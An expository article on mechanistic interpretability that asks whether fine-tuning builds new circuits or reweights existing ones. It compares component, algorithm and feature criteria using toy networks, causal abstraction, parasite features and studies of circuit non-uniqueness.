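# What counts as a new circuit and what counts as a reweighted existing mechanism

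## Circuits, fine-tuning and three ways to ask whether a mechanism is new

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of data or rewards, and post-training is the whole sequence of fine-tuning stages that turns a base model into a released assistant. The assistant can behave very differently from the base model, for example by refusing requests that the base model would have complied with or by doing arithmetic much better.

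Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, want to know whether fine-tuning builds a new circuit or only reweights an old one, so that a mechanism the base model already had acts more strongly or on other inputs. Published answers differ, sometimes about the same experiment. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how a model keeps track of which object is in which box, and concluded that fine-tuning enhanced a mechanism the model already had. In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) cite the same study as an example of fine-tuning that creates additional circuits. Both descriptions fit the results, because two of the tuned models contained the base model's circuit and many extra parts. Whether that counts as a new mechanism depends on what "new" means, and the word has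 at least three meanings in this literature.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. For each token in the text a transformer holds a list of numbers, a vector, and every layer changes that vector by adding something to it. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced a way of looking at this running total as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each part of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Writing h for the stream at the start of a layer, and leaving out some normalisation steps, the layer computes

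h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on to the next layer. At the end, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

An attention layer is a set of attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that position and the ones before it. The better the match, the more of the matching position's value vector the head copies to the current position. Heads are the only parts that move information from one token to another. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that MLP layers usually transform features and retrieve facts. In this field, "component" normally means a head or an MLP layer. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*,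 Li and Subramani (2026) counted 234 components in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B, both small by current standards.

A component is a place where computation happens. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", usually as a direction in its activations. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Researchers moved from neurons to directions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* treats neurons and heads as coordinates of the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. A researcher therefore has to argue that a model has a certain feature, whereas its heads can simply be counted. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found for a concept may be only one of several representations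 of it.

Because layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, the output of any component can feed any later one. Each such connection is an edge. A circuit is a subset of components and edges that reproduces the model's behaviour on a given task. The best-known circuit needs two attention heads. In the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. An early head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C now holds information about the B before it. At the second B, a later head, called the induction head, matches the current token against this copied information, which it needs in order to attend to C and raise C's score.

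### Finding a circuit and testing it

The main tool is activation patching: replacing an internal activation with its value from another input or another model, to see what it causes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, say the output of the MLP in one layer, with the saved one. If "Paris" gains on "Rome", that activation carried information about the landmark. A sweep over all the layers shows where the effect is large. In symbols, the effect of a set of components is

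effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is some score of the output, often the difference between the logits of the two answers.

The choice of the other prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence locates the parts of the model that handle the prompt's language and may miss those that handle the landmark. The direction of the patch also matters. Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the normal one tests whether the normal activations are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use toy logic gates to show that these tests can give different results. If a component responds only when A and B are both correct, restoring A alone has no effect, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour.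 If either A or B is enough, restoring one restores the behaviour, but corrupting one has no effect.

Ablation is less selective. It replaces an activation with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, which removes all the information the activation carried about the particular input. Using the average is a little less arbitrary, since zero has no special meaning inside the network.

To get from single patches to a circuit, researchers patch individual edges and keep the ones that matter. ACDC automates this by working backwards from the output and dropping every edge whose effect falls below a threshold. Faster methods use gradients to estimate all the effects at once. The researcher chooses the threshold, and that choice will matter a good deal later.

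The usual test of the finished circuit is faithfulness: how much of the full model's task performance remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled or replaced. Prakash and colleagues compute it as a plain ratio, the accuracy of the circuit divided by the accuracy of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis (2026)* first subtracts what a fully ablated model scores:

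faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the average score on the task. A circuit that does everything the model does gets 1, and a circuit no better than an empty network gets 0. The same work includes the reverse test, which ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model in place to check that the performance goes away.

*Slaying the Hydra (2026)* points out that a high score shows how much performance the circuit can support, but not how much the intact model depends on it, because other components may take over when the circuit is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Two different circuits can also pass the test on the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome (2026)* calls this "circuit non-uniqueness", and calls it strong when the circuits share few edges. All these results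 hold only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes the entries of the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and MLP outputs, and leaves the architecture as it was, with the same layers, heads and possible edges. Some methods train small extra matrices, but these can be added to the original ones without changing their shape. For example, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy (2026)* trains only the normalisation layers and the heads of a circuit located beforehand, so about 2.4% of the parameters change in each of two Llama models.

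Fine-tuning changes only a model's weights, so a "new circuit" can't mean a new physical part, and every fine-tuned model is literally "reweighted". The subtitle of *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes post-training as tuning a pretrained mechanism. That claim has to rest on more than the fact that only weights changed.

The opposite description comes just as cheaply. Nuti and colleagues prove that any fine-tuned transformer splits exactly, layer by layer, into what the base model's layer would have computed on the same input and an added fine-tuning component. The added component is simply the difference:

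tuned layer = base layer + (tuned layer − base layer)

They scale the second term of this split up and down to see how behaviour changes. But every tuned model can be split this way, whatever training did to it, so the split cannot show that training built something new in any interesting sense.

What is missing is a standard that some fine-tuned models would meet and others would not. An older definition from the philosophy of science, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, take over, is of some help. It treats a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its parts, their operations and how they are organised. Two mechanisms can agree in their parts and differ in their operations, or the other way round, and interpretability researchers have in practice settled on three criteria:

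- By the component criterion, a mechanism is old if the same components and edges carry it.
- By the algorithm criterion, a mechanism is old if it carries out the same steps on the same intermediate quantities, whichever components do so.
- By the feature criterion, a mechanism is old if the base model already represented the features it uses, even if the tuned model combines them differently.

### A network with two detectors

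A network small enough to work out by hand shows how much these can differ. It has two detectors, a and b, each of which is 1 when its property is present in the input and 0 when it is absent, so there are four possible inputs. Both detectors feed one output, y, and the answer is yes if y is above 0.5. Before tuning, y = 1.0a + 0.1b. After tuning, y = 0.1a + 1.0b.

| a | b | y before | Answer before | y after | Answer after |
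|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | no | 0.0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | yes | 0.1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 1.0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | yes | 1.1 | yes |

We can first compare the components. Both connections exist before and after tuning. But if a researcher keeps only weights above 0.5, the circuit is the single edge from a before tuning and the single edge from b afterwards. Each circuit is faithful to its own network, since it gives the right answer on all four inputs with the other edge cut. The standard measure of overlap is IoU, or Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Here it is 0 out of 2, so by this measure the circuit is entirely new.

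Running the old circuit inside the tuned network seems to confirm it. When only the edge from a remains, y never exceeds 0.1 and the answer is always no. That matches the full tuned network on two of the four inputs, so the plain ratio gives a faithfulness of 0.5. A network with both edges cut would do equally well, so subtracting that baseline gives 0.

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.05 puts both edges in both circuits. Both circuits are still perfectly faithful, and their overlap is now 1. The mechanism therefore counts as entirely old instead of entirely new, although neither network has changed.

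The algorithm did change, from "report a" to "report b". If both detectors are 0 and we patch in a = 1, the untuned network switches to yes and the tuned one stays at no. If we patch in b = 1 instead, only the tuned network switches to yes. The algorithm is unchanged if we describe it only as taking a weighted sum and comparing it with 0.5, but that description fits every possible pair of weights, so no amount of tuning could count as a change.

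In this case, the mechanism is old by the feature criterion, whatever the threshold, because both detectors existed before fine-tuning and each still computes what it did then. Fine-tuning changed only how much weight each one gets.

In the toy example, the component and algorithm criteria agree as long as the cut-off is 0.5. They can also disagree in language models. Barez and colleagues report cases from pretraining where the components implementing an algorithm change but the algorithm stays the same, and others where induction heads turn into heads with a different role in learning from examples in the prompt. If we compared only the components, we would count the first kind of change as a new mechanism and the second as an existing one.

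### What depends on the verdict

If the base and fine-tuned models use the same mechanism, findings about one carry over to the other. Prakash and colleagues argue that analysing a fine-tuned model shows how the base model does the same task, which helps when the base model does it too badly to study. They also suggest that responsibly built base models would greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing dangerous behaviour. This second claim doesn't follow from the reuse of old features alone, because a new combination of them can produce behaviour that the base model never showed. Someone who understood both detectors in the toy network perfectly, and knew the rule "report a", would still predict the tuned network's answer correctly on only two of the four inputs.

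It also matters for deciding whether a behaviour is gone or merely unused. The tuned network no longer answers yes to a alone, so a tester who sees only outputs might conclude that training had removed the response. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Such tests therefore cannot establish removal. The detector still works and its edge remains, with a weight of 0.1. Raising that weight above 0.5 restores the old response. If a can exceed 1, the tuned network will also answer yes, with no change to the weight, to any input that pushes a past 5.

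## What theory says about two computations being the same

The algorithm criterion counts a mechanism as old if it carries out the same steps on the same intermediate quantities. Nobody has defined exactly when two programs do that. In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) start from the logician Richard Shore's challenge to define precisely when two programs, perhaps in different languages, express the same algorithm rather than merely compute the same function. The definition would have to be an equivalence relation, and therefore transitive, so if P is equivalent to Q and Q to R, then P is equivalent to R. Blass and his co-authors argue that no such relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm".

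### Euclid's algorithm and its variants

Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder. With 6 and 21 the remainder is 3, and 3 divides 6, so the answer is 3. Euclid himself used repeated subtraction, which reduces 21 to 15, then 9, then 3, and gives the same answer. This is slower but doesn't require division. Most mathematicians would call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

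Another variant replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. Starting from (4, 7), the ordinary version goes to (3, 4) and then (1, 3). The variant goes directly to (1, 4), because 7 is 1 away from 8. Both return 1, but they share no intermediate pair. By the algorithm criterion, taken literally, these are different algorithms, although both are called Euclid's algorithm.

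Two algorithms that differ at one level of description can also be the same at a lower one. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions become the same program. A network's weights are a low-level description too, so anyone comparing the algorithms of two networks has to pick a higher level first.

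Two programs are behaviourally equivalent, in a precise sense, if they have the same possible states, the same starting states and the same rule for getting from one state to the next. Udi Boker suggested to Blass and colleagues that this captures the intuitive notion of sameness, once we agree on what happens in a single step. They reply that it is too strict, because it distinguishes the two versions of Euclid's algorithm and even distinguishes programs that differ only in the names of their variables.

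Much of the disagreement about whether two algorithms are the same comes from people wanting them for different purposes. Suppose one program computes g and another computes f, both quickly and with very little memory, and we need f(g(x)). We can compute g(x), store it and run the second program on it, which is fast but may need a lot of memory. Or we can start the second program and rerun the first whenever it needs another character of g(x), which saves memory but takes much longer. Someone programming a tiny device would consider these different algorithms, while someone with time and memory to spare would consider the difference an implementation detail. A mathematician adapting the method to a new problem may care only about the idea behind it. Blass and colleagues conclude that any useful notion of sameness will depend on some purpose.

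### Chains of small changes

Judgments that two algorithms are the same can fail to be transitive, even when one person makes them for a single purpose. Blass sorts his students' exam papers by dividing them into small piles, sorting each pile by inspection and merging the piles in pairs. With one paper per pile, this is mergesort. With all the papers in one pile, it is insertion sort, a different textbook algorithm. Making the piles slightly bigger hardly seems to change the algorithm, but enough such changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

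A second chain starts from a decision tree with 63 yes/no questions on six levels. The ordinary program starts with the top question, uses each answer to choose the next, and reaches a result after six questions. Another program evaluates all 63 at once and looks up the result in an enormous table. Between them are programs that evaluate the first k questions together, look up how far down the tree the answers lead, and continue one question at a time. Going from k to k + 1 seems like a minor implementation change. But if each program is the same algorithm as its neighbour, then by transitivity the first and last are the same algorithm, which few people would accept.

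Blass and colleagues do not discuss neural networks, but their argument also applies to training. An optimiser changes the weights a little at each step. No single step need create a circuit, but the first and last models may compute in ways that nobody would call the same. In the two-detector network, ninety steps of 0.01 lead from "report a" to "report b", and the answers change at only two of those steps. No step moves the output by more than 0.01, so the only reason to say that new algorithms appear at those two steps is that the cut-off for a yes is 0.5.

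The analogy is imperfect because all the sorting programs in a chain give the same output, whereas a training step can change a model's answers, and a small change in the weights may have a large effect on some inputs. Some training runs may therefore contain a natural break that Blass's piles of exams lack, and only measurements can show whether a given run does. Either way, the tuned model can have a new circuit even if no single step created it, just as a heap of sand can vanish although no single grain made the difference. A clear difference between the original and tuned models also doesn't show that the new circuit appeared at a particular moment. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a cut-off and explain its purpose.

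### What makes up a mechanism

Philosophers of science have terms for what could stay the same between two computations. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists this as one of the three most cited definitions. Another, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka adopt, defines a mechanism in terms of parts, operations and organisation. In the third, by Stuart Glennan, a mechanism is always *for* some behaviour, which it produces through the interaction of its parts.

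The component criterion mostly concerns entities. It also covers some of the organisation, because edges count, but it leaves out activities, so a head that stays in the circuit but starts doing something else still counts as old. The algorithm criterion concerns activities and their order, regardless of which entities perform them.

The feature criterion is harder to place because researchers use "feature" in two senses, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. It can mean the thing inside the model that carries information, such as a direction in its activations, or the property it represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. If a base model already represented a property, but along a different direction from the one the tuned model uses, the content is therefore old and the vehicle is new.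 Neither sense covers how features are organised, which is what changes when fine-tuning recombines old features.

Glennan defines a mechanism as being "for some behaviour", which causes a difficulty because fine-tuning often changes that behaviour. Suppose a base model never refuses harmful requests and the tuned model does. If the behaviour to be explained is refusing such requests, the base model has no mechanism for it and the tuned model's mechanism is trivially new. If the behaviour is choosing a reply that suits the kind of request, both models do it and the mechanism may well be old. Researchers therefore have to describe the behaviour in a way that covers both models before they compare mechanisms. This was easy for Prakash and colleagues, because their base model could already keep track of objects in boxes, though less well than the tuned model.

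Williams and colleagues also reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which is the real level, and they choose a level based on what they want to explain or control. Some decompositions are still better than others, because a description of a mechanism implies what will happen if we interfere with one of its parts, and we can test that.

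### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, build a formal theory on this kind of check. They treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models, each consisting of variables and rules for computing them. The network's variables are its activations. The algorithm's variables are its inputs, its intermediate quantities and its output. Two maps connect the models:

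- τ turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm.
- ω turns an intervention on the network, which fixes some activations, into an intervention on the algorithm, which fixes some of its variables.

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under these maps if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

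The commuting condition requires that we get the same result whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the output, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm.

In practice, researchers build τ one variable at a time. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of activations, the groups don't overlap, and τ ignores the remaining activations. Geiger and colleagues prove that every such alignment amounts to dropping some variables, merging others into one, and merging values, for example by treating all activations above some level as "true".

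The interventions are usually a form of activation patching, carried out on the network and the algorithm in parallel. An interchange intervention patches one intermediate value from a run on a source input into a run on a base input ("base" here has nothing to do with the base model). We do this to a variable in the algorithm and to the matching activations in the network, and compare the outputs. Interchange accuracy, usually written IIA, is the graded version of the commuting condition:

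IIA = share of interchange interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

Features usually lie along directions rather than in single neurons, so researchers often apply an invertible map to the activations and do the swap in the new coordinates. Distributed alignment search learns such a map, normally a rotation, by training it to make the network's output match the algorithm's after each swap. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). They could not tell from the weights how it did this, but after a learned rotation the network fit the obvious algorithm, which compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results.

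### An adder before and after tuning

A small example shows how this makes "same algorithm before and after fine-tuning" testable. A network adds three inputs, p, q and r, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden units, u and v, and outputs u + v. The proposed algorithm first computes S = p + q and then S + r. In the base network, u = p + q and v = r. After fine-tuning, u = p and v = q + r. Both networks give the correct sum for all eight inputs, so tests that compare only outputs can't distinguish them.

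We can align S with u and use (0, 0, 1) as the base input and (0, 1, 0) as the source. In the algorithm, S from the source is 1 and r from the base is 1, so the output after the swap is 2. The base network also gives 1 + 1 = 2. In the tuned network, u from the source is 0 and v from the base is 1, so the output is 1 instead of the predicted 2. The table gives the results for all 64 pairs of inputs and includes a third network, which is the base network with its two units exchanged.

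| Network | u | v | Ordinary accuracy | IIA with S aligned to u | IIA with S aligned to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | p + q | r | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Tuned | p | q + r | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Base with units exchanged | r | p + q | 1 | 0.31 | 1 |

No map would make the algorithm fit the tuned network's hidden units perfectly, because the inputs (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) both give u = 0 and v = 1, but S is 0 for one and 1 for the other. The network with exchanged units does carry out the algorithm, but in a different place. A researcher who reused the alignment from the base network would get 0.31 there and might report a new algorithm. Fitting a new alignment to each network is closer to the algorithm criterion, because keeping the old one also tests whether the computation has stayed in the same place, which is part of the component criterion.

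Whether two networks count as running the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include in the algorithm. If we drop S and describe the algorithm only as "output p + q + r", all three networks implement it, so tuning has not changed the algorithm. If we add a variable for every unit and require each variable to stay in its particular unit, even exchanging the units makes a new algorithm. Causal abstraction provides a test only after the researcher has chosen the level of detail.

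When fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, one algorithm can't exactly fit both the original and the fine-tuned model, because they give different answers to the same input. Researchers can limit the comparison to a task both models perform, or they can write an algorithm with an adjustable setting and test whether everything except the setting carries over. The second option works only if the setting is less flexible than the weighted sum in the two-detector network, which fits every pair of weights.

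### When the map can be anything

The adder's tuned network failed because its hidden units had lost information. Real language models mostly keep it, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this makes the test far too easy to pass if the map between activations and algorithm may be arbitrarily complex. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as finite texts do.
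- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, provided we swap in only values that some input could produce. Since each hidden state comes from only one input, a complex enough map can itself identify that input, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and return a hidden state that leads to that output.

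The assumptions are plausible. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all its inputs distinct. The third assumption can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every possible output.

Sutter and colleagues also trained a small three-layer network to compare two pairs, and tested both rotations and flexible non-linear maps on it. With rotations, interchange accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the intermediate results were no longer available in usable form. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps. The most complex maps scored above 80% on untrained networks with random weights. One proposed algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their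 map was too small for it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

The results for language models are more worrying. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, recording the order of the names. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every stage of training, including before the first step, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The algorithm could also be fitted to models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because they violate its last assumption.

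The maps did badly on sentences with names that were not in their own training data, because they had partly memorised the examples. This is one reason not to conclude from these scores that the algorithm was there from the start and the model's training added nothing. Testing a map on new material is a useful check for memorisation.

The usual reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as it should in a good test. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy.

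Restricting the test to linear maps also means it will miss algorithms that use non-linearly encoded features, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some features this way. If fine-tuning changed a representation non-linearly without changing what the model does with it, the old algorithm could appear to be gone when the base and tuned models are compared with a linear test. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case.

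### Parasite features

Linear maps are not safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how such a map can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one mechanism. One direction separates the inputs by some property. The other steers the output. When a linear map isolates a single coordinate, swapping that coordinate changes the hidden state h as follows:

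h(new) = h(base) + [r · (h(source) − h(base))] w

The map reads from direction r and writes to direction w, and the two directions can differ.

Suppose one neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is a man (−1) or a woman (+1), and no later part of the model uses it. A second coordinate makes the model prefer "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. The singular subjects "man" and "woman" give (−1, −1) and (1, −1). To swap from "woman" into "man", we measure the difference between these states along r = (1, 0), which is 2, and add that multiple of w = (1, 1) to the state for "man". The new state is (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1), so the model now prefers "are". It looks as if the subject's gender controls the number of the verb, although we could delete the gender neuron without changing any of the model's answers.

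The same thing happened in a real model, Pythia 1B. Maps only slightly more flexible than rotations made gender appear to control verb number, even on test sentences not used to train the maps. Nobody would believe in that mechanism, so it does little harm. A second case, in Llama 3.1 8B, is less obvious. The model adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had included the hypothesis that it uses a variable for carrying the one. Rotations failed to find this variable, but the more flexible maps found something that changed the answer by 10, as carrying should.

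Two checks suggest that this was also a parasite. Deleting the plane that the map had found lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. The same method could also make the supposed carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. A model that adds correctly does not need a variable that adds 7 when the last digits sum to more than 9.

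The deletion test is weaker than it looks because other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one. *Parasite Features* also leaves open the possibility that the model represents the carry non-linearly. More seriously, its definition of a parasite relies on the two directions being causally independent, which the paper does not formally define. English grammar is enough to decide whether gender and verb number are independent. In less familiar cases, researchers would already need to know something about the mechanism to tell a parasite from a genuine feature.

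In a comparison between a base and a tuned model, maps that are too flexible favour the verdict "old", and maps that are too simple favour "new". A base model represents many properties and has many directions that steer its output, so a flexible map can assemble from these a mechanism that fine-tuning then appears only to have reused. A high score in both models is much better evidence of a shared algorithm if the same kind of map scores poorly on a network with random weights, and on an algorithm that nobody believes the models use, such as the one where the carry adds 7.

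## Experiments on small networks whose algorithm is known

Nobody knows for certain which algorithm a large language model uses, so a researcher who reports that fine-tuning created a new algorithm can't check that claim against a known answer. Some small networks allow this check, because a computer can go through every possible circuit in a network of a few neurons, and programmers can write an algorithm by hand and compile it into a transformer's weights.

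### Every circuit in a network that computes XOR

The logical function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then looked for every explanation of the network that passes the field's usual tests. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a model whose parameters the data can determine uniquely. They call an explanation identifiable if no other explanation of the same behaviour passes the same tests.

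The researchers searched in both directions used in interpretability. In one search, they started by locating the computation. They listed all the circuits (here, subsets of neurons and connections), ran each one as if it were a complete network, and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by looking for a cut-off that divides the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s. In the other search, they started from an algorithm, meaning a particular arrangement of gates that computes XOR, and looked for groups of neurons that match its intermediate steps with an interchange accuracy of 1. Neither search found a unique answer at any stage.

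| What might have been unique | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Gives the right answer on its own | 85 |
| The reading of a given circuit | Gates fit the neurons' activations | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Interchange accuracy of 1 | Both of the two tried |
| The place where an algorithm runs | Interchange accuracy of 1 | 159 for the two algorithms together |

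Multiplying the first two rows gives 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. Most are incompatible because they put different gates in the network or the same gates in different places.

A second XOR network of the same size has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. One of its circuits, which has 24 readings, helps to show how such numbers arise. A cut-off of −0.003 for one of the circuit's first-layer neurons separates the input (1, 1) from the other three, which makes the neuron a NAND gate, giving 0 only when both inputs are 1. A cut-off of 0.321 separates (0, 0) from the others, which makes the same neuron a NOR gate, giving 1 only when both inputs are 0. With either cut-off, the remaining neurons can be read so that the circuit computes XOR.

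If we interpret this neuron as NAND and its neighbour as NOR, one neuron in the next layer fits both "NAND or NOR" and "copy NAND". These differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, and no input produces that combination. Activation patching could produce it by taking the two activations from different inputs, so a stricter test might remove this ambiguity. Interventions don't resolve every ambiguity, though. The search that starts from algorithms uses them throughout, and 4 of the 56 formulas it tried still fit the second network perfectly.

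When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. The counts from the first search are lower bounds, because that search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. When they trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and showed no clear trend after that.

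The experiments also included a slightly more realistic network, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. It was too big to search completely, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help us predict or control the network, so several explanations can be equally good. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a dispute about distributed alignment search, a method that learns a rotation before swapping activations. Critics argued that its interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders answered, among other things, that the resulting explanations still let us predict and manipulate the model.

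People who want a unique explanation need stricter tests. Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough, because that would mean rejecting an entirely different candidate for having one more node, and sparsity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues think it would help to require that an explanation cover all of the network's states and include a reason for each omitted component. They also accept that uniqueness may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make identical predictions.

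The pragmatic view, that we can use any explanation that works for controlling a model, is less suited to comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. The comparison requires choosing an explanation for each model, and we can choose different explanations even when the models are identical. If a researcher had picked one of the 45,543 explanations of the XOR network before it was "fine-tuned" without changing any weights, and a different one afterward, they would almost certainly have reported a new mechanism.

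An obvious control is to run the extraction twice on the unchanged base model and measure how much the results differ. Another useful test is whether an explanation found in the base model also holds in the tuned one. If it does, the old mechanism is still there and still sufficient, whatever else the tuned model contains.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from this non-uniqueness and compare whole families of networks instead of single explanations. They define an interpretation as an algorithm described at a fixed level of detail, and they call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them test whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is.

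Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so their procedure, called congruity, works with a sample:

1. In each of the two models, find components that make no difference to its answers on the task.
2. Alter or ablate those components to produce variants of each model. Since the altered parts don't matter, the variants should still implement the same interpretation as the original.
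3. Draw two variants of the first model, F₁ and F₁*, and two of the second, F₂ and F₂*. Run them on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
4. Check whether F₁ is closer to its sibling F₁* than to F₂, and whether F₂ is closer to F₂* than to F₁.
5. Repeat this many times. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of rounds in which the sibling was closer.

The score is then

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

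"Closer" refers to how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's. If H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two networks, with all the layers joined together, the distance between them is

d = max( min ‖A·H₁ − H₂‖ , min ‖H₁ − B·H₂‖ )

where each minimum is over linear maps A or B that do not stretch any vector.

If two models have the same interpretation, a variant of one model should be closer to its sibling than to a variant of the other model about half the time. Both shares should then be about one half, which gives a congruity of about 1. If siblings are always closer, both shares are 1 and congruity is 0.

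Congruity can be 1 even when the two models' variants are perfectly distinguishable, because the formula also gives 1 when p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0. Those values could arise if one model's variants form a tight cluster and the other's lie far apart from one another all around it. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would be safer.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two results are the same.

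Six algorithms were each compiled into a transformer, and 100 variants of each transformer were trained, with two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer. The training pushed each variant to respond to interventions as the compiled original does, which is good reason to think the variants share its algorithm. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the other two. If p₁ and p₂ are equal, 0.43 means the sibling was closer in about 79% of rounds, and 0.01 means it was closer in more than 99%. The method separated the two broad approaches almost perfectly and scored the sorting algorithms as partly similar because they share a first step. The four sorting algorithms count as one algorithm if the description is "sort, then check",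 and as four if it includes how they check.

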